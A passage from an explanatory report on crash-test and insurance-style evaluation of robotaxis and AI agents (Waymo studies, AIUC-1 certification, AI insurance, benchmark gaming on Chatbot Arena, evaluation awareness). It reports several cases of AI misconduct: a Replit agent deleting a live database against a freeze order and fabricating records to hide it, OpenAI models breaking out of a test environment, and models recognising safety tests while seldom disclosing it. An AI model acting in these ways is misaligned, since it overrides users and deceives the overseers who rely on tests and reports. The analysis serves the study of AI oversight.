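The San Francisco results are harder to interpret because the figures for human drivers include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If city streets have more crashes per mile than the surrounding areas, the study understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

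Sorting reports by hand is subjective, but misjudgements are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers rejected 308 reports about Waymo's driverless cars as too minor, and they would have had to be wrong about roughly 45% of them for Waymo's overall rate to match that of human drivers. Across all companies, the federal data record police involvement in only 16% of the rejected crashes.

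### Injuries and empty cars

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. This figure comes from only 14 crashes, and the severity of seven more crashes was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, the rate would still be about 72% lower.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this problem using the more serious driverless crashes of all companies. About 28% of these crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so the empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the 28% and 66% rates.

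Most of the IIHS's result holds despite this. Even if Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as human drivers' crashes, 68% fewer crashes would have meant 68% fewer injury crashes. Empty cars can help explain why the reduction was 81% instead. In the IIHS data, 45% of crashes involving occupied Waymo cars caused an injury or had unknown severity, close to the 42% for human drivers. Waymo's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from having fewer crashes rather than milder ones, although the data included only 33 occupied Waymo cars.

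The study also leaves out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not run driverless trips in those years. It removes these roads from the human figures too, so the comparison is fair, but it does not measure how Waymo performs on them. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can beat that average and still crash where a careful driver would not.

### Who holds the data

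Insurers fund the IIHS, which paid for the study. The figures for human drivers came from state police records and federal mileage estimates, but Waymo supplied its own mileage, and the operators wrote the crash reports. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. The study is therefore less independent of Waymo than an IIHS crash test of a car bought from a dealer is of the carmaker, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

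Operators' wording can affect how others interpret a crash. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the written reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of these that way. The IIHS researchers relied less on the wording because they could also see coded entries for airbags and injuries, but companies had blacked out parts of nearly every report and the whole text of some.

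Other companies' safety is much harder to judge. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes without a driver, but nobody outside the company can turn that number into a reliable crash rate. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over its failure to report fully on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the public figures may come from an unusually safe operator.

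Teoh and colleagues want the government to require monthly mileage reports by location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also ask for one main record per crash, standard descriptions of damage, and a ban on blacking out an entire report. Harkey said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo also supports a standard reporting system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*.

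### Swiss Re's insurance claims

Researchers who use insurance claims don't have to guess which crashes a person would have reported. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims (demands for payment from the party held responsible) against Waymo and human drivers. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that their first study found no bodily injury claims against Waymo and 76% fewer property damage claims than against human drivers. The study argued that claims follow more consistent reporting standards than police reports.

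*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, the larger follow-up by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, which is a reduction of 88% and 92%. Compared with drivers of newer cars that had automatic braking and similar features, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

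Two injury claims are few but still informative. A fleet averaging seven over that distance could occasionally have only two by chance, but even seven would be about 73% below the human figure. Both claims were unresolved when Waymo announced the results.

The Swiss Re study probably shows a larger advantage than the IIHS study because it counts liability claims, which mostly reflect crashes in which someone blamed Waymo, and Waymo's cars seldom hit other vehicles. The IIHS study counted every police-reportable crash, whoever caused it. In that study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

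The claims study is less independent. Swiss Re supplied the human baseline, drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, but Waymo supplied its own record and published the paper. Four of the six authors also wrote Waymo's crash studies. Swiss Re has a financial reason to measure risk accurately, but it may also hope to insure robotaxi fleets. The IIHS study is valuable partly because it found a large advantage using different data and had no Waymo researchers among its authors.

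### Staged tests and road records

A carmaker can design for a 25% overlap or a foam block of known size, but it can't prepare in the same way for 50 million miles of unscripted traffic. The operator still chooses where to drive, though, and its cars may do worse elsewhere. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes.

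Road records are also out of date by the time they are published. The IIHS published its study in July 2026, but the latest crashes in it were from December 2024. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how insurers can set prices when driving conditions change. The IIHS study covers about a quarter of that distance. Teoh and colleagues say their result applies to Waymo's current technology, but it is an average over several years of changing software.

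Rare events take much longer to measure than common ones. Waymo acknowledged in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that when the mileage is small, a low count, or even zero, only sets a bound on the true risk. In the IIHS data, human drivers had a police-reportable crash about every 250,000 miles, so 50 million miles were plenty for comparing those crashes. They were involved in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles, too rarely for the same comparison.

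Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. A fleet would need to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than that of human drivers. Insurers of most other AI products have far fewer recorded losses and no obvious unit, like miles driven, for measuring exposure. A staged test, however, can expose a serious weakness in an afternoon, before anyone buys the product.

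## Certification and insurance for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing software with little human supervision. Insurers can judge a robotaxi fleet by its crashes per mile, but they have no such record for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, instead uses staged tests and arranges insurance for agents that pass. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

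AIUC is the closest AI counterpart to the IIHS, but its customers are the companies whose products it tests.

### How an agent earns a certificate

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, lists what a company must do to control its agent. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), includes the whole list. It has 51 current requirements in six areas, some of them optional:

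| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection, which is text that tricks an agent into obeying an attacker |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact |
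| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, while the IIHS usually takes years to introduce a new crash test. The July 2026 revision covers agents that write software. It requires their makers to keep passwords and other secrets out of the agents' inputs, outputs and logs, and to steer the agents away from writing code with known security flaws.

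These rules would not have prevented one of the best-known failures of a coding agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. AIUC-1 covers that kind of failure in its separate requirements on unauthorised actions and unsafe use of software tools.

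Trout and several of his co-authors work for AIUC, so their comparison of AIUC-1 with other standards isn't neutral, but one difference they point out is easy to check. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations, while AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards against them and requires the agent to pass tests. Trout and colleagues compare this testing to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes.

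To get a certificate, a company first fixes the ways its agent falls short of the standard. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC then tests the agent with simulated attacks, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's work. It repeats the technical tests every quarter and the audit every year.

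Insurers also use the test results to help set premiums. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $10,000. The insurer should expect to pay out $100,000 a year, and it adds its costs, its profit and a margin for bad years to get the premium.

The one-in-100,000 figure is hard to estimate because the tests consist largely of attacks, while most customers ask ordinary questions. An agent that fails 1% of the tests may therefore fail in far fewer than 1% of its real conversations. Insurers would need claims records to work out how to convert one rate into the other. The IIHS had such records when it designed its new whiplash test and chose measurements that matched injury claims, but AI insurers mostly have to guess.

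### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February, the AI voice company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had become the first company to hold an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents that handle customer support, sales and scheduling for other businesses.

ElevenLabs says AIUC put the agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on documented AI failures. It also says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness. It doesn't report how many tests the agents failed, or whether it fixed anything and had them retested.

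The tests average about 417 per category, which is too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if the agents passed all 417 and the tests were independent, the true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. But the tests probably aren't independent. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes in its article *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that many scenarios are versions of the same attack.

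ElevenLabs also had a chance to prepare. According to Mindgard, AIUC added a large set of controls for voice agents in January 2026, a month before the announcement, and ElevenLabs was among the companies that gave technical advice on the standard. This advice may well have improved the standard, because a maker knows its product's weak points, but it also means that ElevenLabs was not tested against requirements that were new to it.

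AIUC's policy with ElevenLabs covers financial losses from hallucinations and leaked data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something wrong. The company did not announce the policy's limit, its premium or which losses it excludes. AIUC's policies go up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

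Neither ElevenLabs nor AIUC named the insurers that would pay a claim. Kvist called them "leading insurers" in the announcement. Mindgard names Beazley, a London insurer, as one of AIUC's partners, but gives no source and does not link Beazley to this policy.

The certificate doesn't cover every agent that customers build on the platform. ElevenLabs says such agents are "up to 75% of the way towards certification" and that one customer, whose agent answers property enquiries, finished the process in four weeks. The rest matters because the customer decides what its agent knows, which systems it can reach and what it may do without approval. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certifying a provider does not show that a particular customer has set up its agent properly. Similarly, the 2015 Ford F-150's good rating applied to only one cab.

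### AIUC and the IIHS compared

| Question | IIHS | AIUC |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for testing? | Car insurers | The company that wants the certificate |
| Who chooses the tester and the product? | The IIHS chooses the car and usually buys it from a dealer | The company chooses the agent, the scope and the auditor, and AIUC runs the technical tests |
| What does the public see? | Ratings from good to poor | Certificates for agents that pass |
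| Does the tester lose money when it is wrong? | Not directly, but its member insurers pay claims | Partly, if the certified company also buys insurance |
| Does anyone hold pooled claims data? | Yes, for over 85% of the US private car market | No, insurers have not yet built a shared AI database |

By these measures, AIUC is not an insurer-funded testing body. It looks more like Underwriters Laboratories (UL) after manufacturers began to pay for its tests. But UL collected its fee whether or not a product passed, whereas AIUC can sell insurance only to companies that earn a certificate, so it has more to gain financially when a company passes.

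Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent assessment by a cybersecurity executive, compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC would struggle to dismiss the comparison because, according to TBPN Digest, it modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

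AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too. By Mindgard's account, however, a licensed insurer pays the claims, while AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and takes a commission. Part of that commission may depend on the size of the claims, in which case AIUC would lose some income after a bad certificate, but much less than the insurer would. If a company took the certificate without buying a policy, AIUC would lose nothing except reputation.

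The insurers behind the policies have a stronger reason to want honest tests, and they could refuse to back AIUC if its certificates proved worthless. Losing their backing would be a real penalty for AIUC, but it would come only after policyholders had filed enough claims to show a pattern.

Zeltser sees two further weaknesses. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the company decides which part of its product to submit, and auditors who want repeat business may not examine it closely. A second firm, Sensiba, already has provisional accreditation, and more competition between auditors could make this worse. Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking which model, tools and data the audit covered. Zeltser still regards the report as useful evidence that somebody tested the agent's controls.

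IIHS ratings also let buyers compare products, which AIUC-1 certificates do not. A certificate shows only that an agent passed, and the many agents without one may have failed, never applied or still be going through the process. This makes it much harder to embarrass a careless company, and embarrassment seems to have prompted Volkswagen to act in China.

AIUC's staff seem to think the field also needs another kind of body. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up a research organisation similar to the IIHS to study failures that could spread across many AI agents. No single insurer has enough reason to pay for that work alone. Car insurers solved the same problem by splitting the cost of the IIHS.

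### Selling AI cover and excluding it

AIUC is one of several specialists. Munich Re has sold aiSure, the oldest of these products, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for the AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Munich Re therefore pays for its own testing mistakes more directly than AIUC or the IIHS does.

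Armilla, a Canadian firm, sells cover for hallucinations, poor performance and breaches of regulations, and insurers in the Lloyd's of London market carry the risk. Its policies have limits of $25 million or more, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Testudo, which began selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. It offers US companies up to $8.5 million in cover, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*.

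Larger insurers have moved more cautiously. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. AXA XL has offered an AI extension to its cyber policy since October 2024, but only to companies that develop or run their own generative models. The extension doesn't cover the much larger number of businesses that simply use ChatGPT.

Most cover for AI agents is still unintentional. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from "silent" cover, which means older policies that don't explicitly include or exclude AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in professional, public liability, cyber and directors' insurance.

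Insurers are now removing coverage for AI from their policies. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to figures that CSIS gathered. A filing by W. R. Berkley would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its coverage merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the lawsuit. AIG has permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

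A business may not notice that its cover has shrunk. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers often narrow cover through a changed definition or a new question on the application form, without a clause headed "AI exclusion". CSIS gives the example of cyber policies, which may not cover damage by an agent acting on its own if "user" means an employee or contractor. Cover for such damage became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

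Insurers have little reason to make AI agents safer unless they cover them explicitly. Under silent cover, an insurer doesn't know it covers an agent and so won't inspect it. If the policy excludes the agent, the insurer won't pay when it fails. Explicit cover creates the incentive that led fire insurers to test wiring, but the market for it is still small.

### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers have few past losses to learn from, and those vary enormously in size. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI-generated likenesses of its executives. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. These losses also have different causes, and an average of them would be useless for setting a premium.

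AI agents also change faster than insurers can build up claims records. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. A car model stays much the same for several years, so an insurer can use last year's claims to price next year's policy. A customer's AI agent may have a new model, new tools and new permissions before its annual policy comes up for renewal.

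The most serious obstacle is that one failure could affect many customers at once. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their failures are independent, it should expect about 100 claims and will very rarely see more than 130. It can safely hold enough money to pay them. If all 10,000 instead rely on one AI model that has a 1% chance of failing for everyone, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims.

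The real market lies between these extremes. Three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, but each offers several models, and most software developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. Car insurers face a milder version of this problem, because a weak door pillar affects every car of that model. But those cars crash one at a time, over many years, whereas a faulty update to an AI model can reach all its users on the same day.

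For now, insurers deal with this risk through low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. This makes financial sense but is bad for safety, because an insurer that doesn't cover a kind of failure has little reason to test for it. Fire insurers, similarly, had no reason to ask what asbestos did to people's lungs. AIUC-1 fits this pattern, since it includes requirements for companies to vet their model providers but no controls for the providers themselves.

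CSIS puts more weight on insurers' inability to see what their customers do with AI. A company knows which model it uses and how closely its staff supervise it, but the insurer mostly doesn't. Careless companies may therefore be the most eager to buy cover, and careful ones may become less careful once they have it. Certification could help even if the tests are imperfect, because the insurer would at least learn what the agent is and what it can do.

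### Does the retreat slow adoption?

CSIS describes insurers' approach to AI as regulation by withdrawal. In earlier cases, such as workplace injuries, insurers eventually offered cover to businesses that accepted safety conditions. With AI, most have only withdrawn cover. CSIS argues that many businesses will treat an uninsurable activity almost as if it were illegal, citing the oil tankers that stopped carrying Iranian crude in 2012 after sanctions cut off their insurance.

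Insurers have more leverage over tankers than over companies that use AI, because nearly all major oil ports require ships to have liability insurance, while few companies need AI insurance to deploy a chatbot. Businesses more than quadrupled their spending on frontier AI in 2025, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite, even though insurers were already filing exclusions. Most of those businesses still had silent cover, however, so the effect of exclusions on AI spending will become clearer as their policies renew.

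The leading AI developers have also operated with very little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover against claims that could run to billions. Large companies can instead set money aside for claims or create an in-house insurer.

Smaller companies are more exposed, partly because of their contracts with AI developers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for a model and causes a $5 million loss with it could recover at most 1% of that loss from OpenAI. If the firm's own insurer has excluded AI, it must pay the rest itself. CSIS's argument therefore seems right for small and medium-sized firms in risky fields, but doubtful as a forecast for the whole economy.

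Surveys show that businesses are worried about AI, but they don't show that insurance would change businesses' behaviour. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. In another, of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though people often express interest in a product before they see its price.

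AIUC has estimated that insurers' choices could add or remove about $200 billion of US output after ten years. The estimate starts from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that AI will raise US output by 5.4%. AIUC then changed the US score on an IMF index of readiness for AI from 0.77 to 0.79 in the good case and 0.71 in the bad one, and scaled the gain in proportion. AIUC chose the size of those changes itself, so the $200 billion follows from an assumption about how much insurance matters and can't be evidence for that assumption.

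### What certification does to losses

It is too early to know whether certification reduces losses. The first policy based on AIUC-1 is less than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of claims at certified and uncertified companies. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that assurance and certification do not guarantee safety, and warned that relying on a few testers or methods could produce "correlated false confidence".

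One reason for optimism is that the process makes companies look for faults and fix them. ElevenLabs reports that its property customer's agent became more secure during the four weeks of testing. The company is describing its own customer, but thousands of simulated attacks very likely turned up some faults worth fixing. Sprinkler makers similarly improved their products after Merrill's first reports.

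AIUC also has figures that suggest AI is becoming safer per use. From 2023 to 2025, an index of reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew about four and a half times each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and AIUC-1 can't have caused the fall because it first appeared in 2025. Total reported incidents still roughly quadrupled, and the worst ones seem to be getting worse.

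Experience with cyber insurance is less encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security and enforced it inconsistently. Trout and colleagues see some later improvement, as insurers agreed to require basic protections such as a second login step. Both accounts suggest that an insurer won't insist on safety just because it pays the claims, since customers can leave for a rival that asks fewer questions.

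Pooled data has helped in anaesthesia. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began studying confidential claims together after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used what they learned to write safer procedures. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances must have contributed, but the project shows that competing insurers can share claims and act on them.

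CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, to which pilots and others report near misses in confidence. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database and governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. Insurers may resist sharing data, because each hopes its own will help it set better prices than its rivals. That advantage should be small in AI, where data go out of date within months.

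Even with good data, it would be difficult to compare certified and uncertified companies fairly. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, just as careful drivers may choose safer cars, and this would make certification look more effective than it is. But companies that expect trouble may be the most eager to get insured, which would make certification look less effective.

A study would also need a large sample. If 4% of uncertified companies make a claim in a year and certification halves that rate, the study would need roughly 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If collecting the claims took a year, AIUC would revise the standard about four times in that period.

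## AI models that are prepared for their tests or recognise them

Until AI insurers have claims records, they have to rely mostly on tests, as regulators do. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to help decide which models the European Union's AI Act treats as a systemic risk. They reviewed about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, and gaming is among the flaws those studies repeatedly report. Because they looked only for criticism, their review shows how benchmarks can go wrong but not how often they do.

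A carmaker usually has to change the car to do better in a crash test. An AI developer can also submit whichever version of a model scores best, or train the model on the test itself. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, though nobody intended them to.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena, a public website created in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In early April 2025 Meta's new model, Maverick, rose to second place, which puzzled users who had tried it and found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, the Arena version was slightly different from the one users had, and was "optimized for conversationality". Ford had similarly strengthened the F-150 cab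 that it expected the IIHS to crash-test, but that cab was on sale to the public.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, which included Maverick, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers used records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the site in early 2025 to identify the developers of models listed under code names.

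Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to visitors less often than rivals' models.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π. The chance that model A beats model B is:

π of A ÷ (π of A + π of B)

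The site converts strengths into points, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Because each model gets a limited number of votes, its score depends partly on luck.

Suppose a company enters ten variants, each with a true score of 1,200, and luck typically moves a score by about 10 points (the standard deviation). The measured scores might be 1,183, 1,190, 1,194, 1,196, 1,199, 1,201, 1,204, 1,207, 1,211 and 1,215. They average 1,200, but the company releases the last variant and the public sees 1,215.

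This is a typical result, because the best of ten equal variants scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. A rival that entered only one, better model, with a true score of 1,208, would still rank lower about three times in four. Each additional variant adds less to the average gain, which would be about 20 points with 27 variants and about 22 with 50.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

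### The operator's reply

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. By its count, which includes image models, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

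The point about noise is correct, but the criticism still applies because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from ordinary noise, as the invented example shows.

LMArena is more persuasive on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing but reported the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the gain was determined by the spread of simulated scores, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. If the variants were equally good, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 5 points, half the figure in the invented example.

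The gain from luck also shrinks after release as new votes come in. If a score included 3,000 votes from the testing period, another 3,000 would roughly halve that gain. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

Even when a model is scored on fresh votes, private testing still lets its developer find the variant that Arena voters like best. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Private testing serves that purpose only if the voters want what other users want. Singh and colleagues note that many visitors are software developers and that the site limits the length of questions. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

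The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena avoided the question of cherry-picking in its first public reply. He argued that the public could also have learned from the hidden scores how well a company builds models in general. In its longer reply, LMArena doesn't explain how the Maverick entry fitted its stated policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

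Carmakers have less opportunity to do this. A company could in principle crash a design twice and submit the better result to the IIHS, but each attempt would destroy a car, and the IIHS sometimes repeats the test itself. An AI developer can create another variant with a little extra training, and the public does the testing on the Arena for free.

### When training absorbs the test

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer it has seen, so the score no longer shows whether it could have worked the answer out. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published.

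The Arena should be harder to contaminate because its visitors write new questions every day, but some questions recur. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 questions that the site had sent to Cohere and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when very similar questions were counted. A developer with many of one month's questions can therefore partly anticipate the next month's test.

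Large companies have far more of these questions than anyone else. A developer that runs its own model receives every question put to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only a fifth of the data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, by the researchers' estimate, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models together. (Anyone can download an open-weight model.)

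To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of one small model, varying only how much of the training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions with answers judged by another AI model, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of training material from the Arena | Wins against a rival model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
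|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve the exam score. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a machine, so the result doesn't show that a company could gain as much on the Arena. Singh and colleagues answer that rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6%. That agreement may not hold for a model trained on Arena material, so the size of the gain on the Arena remains uncertain. The experiment is much stronger evidence that training for one test can raise the score on that test and leave general ability unchanged.

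Keeping the questions secret would not fully solve this problem. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, from training for the kinds of task the test contains. Suppose ten skills matter equally to users and a published benchmark covers four of them. A developer that cares only about its score will spend its whole training budget on those four, even if it never sees a question in advance.

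Truong and colleagues prove more generally that if testers know only some of the tasks that matter, no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee that developers will build the best model overall. They assume that developers care only about the score. Real developers also have customers, who may leave if the other six skills are poor but are unlikely to notice a weakness that shows up only in rare emergencies.

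Training a model for a kind of task closely resembles what carmakers did with the small overlap test. The driver's side of the 2015 Toyota RAV4 really was stronger in that crash, and a model trained on Arena questions is better at answering such questions. Contamination has no good parallel in crash testing. Steel added for a test still protects people in similar crashes, but a model that has memorised 500 answers may be no better at the 501st question.

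### Safety training that fits one test

Safety tests have the same weakness. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, compared several ways of training older versions of the company's Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

Other training carried over to quite different situations. When the researchers taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test that used fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

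Like the passenger-side crash test for cars, the separate audits checked whether good results held up beyond the first test. A buyer who saw only the first test might have thought both kinds of training had worked. However, Anthropic was studying its own older models, and an audit is still a test, so good audit results are weaker evidence than good behaviour in real use.

Safety scores can also rise without any safety training. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that results on many AI safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability. A higher score may therefore mean only that the model is more capable, which could make it more dangerous if misused.

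### Models that recognise a test

A car does not detect that it is in a crash test. The closest the car industry has come to this is Volkswagen's diesel software, which recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them, as the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas AI models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown, without anyone having to program them to do so.

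Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. The model may state this in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand, or the signs may appear only in its internal activity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

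Models may also become less likely to mention that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looked only for open remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

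The research lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

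The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Mythos 5.2 also suspects a test in real use. If it did so in 95% of ordinary conversations, it could hardly behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, whereas a rate of only 5% would let it tell the two apart almost perfectly.

### What the suspicion changes

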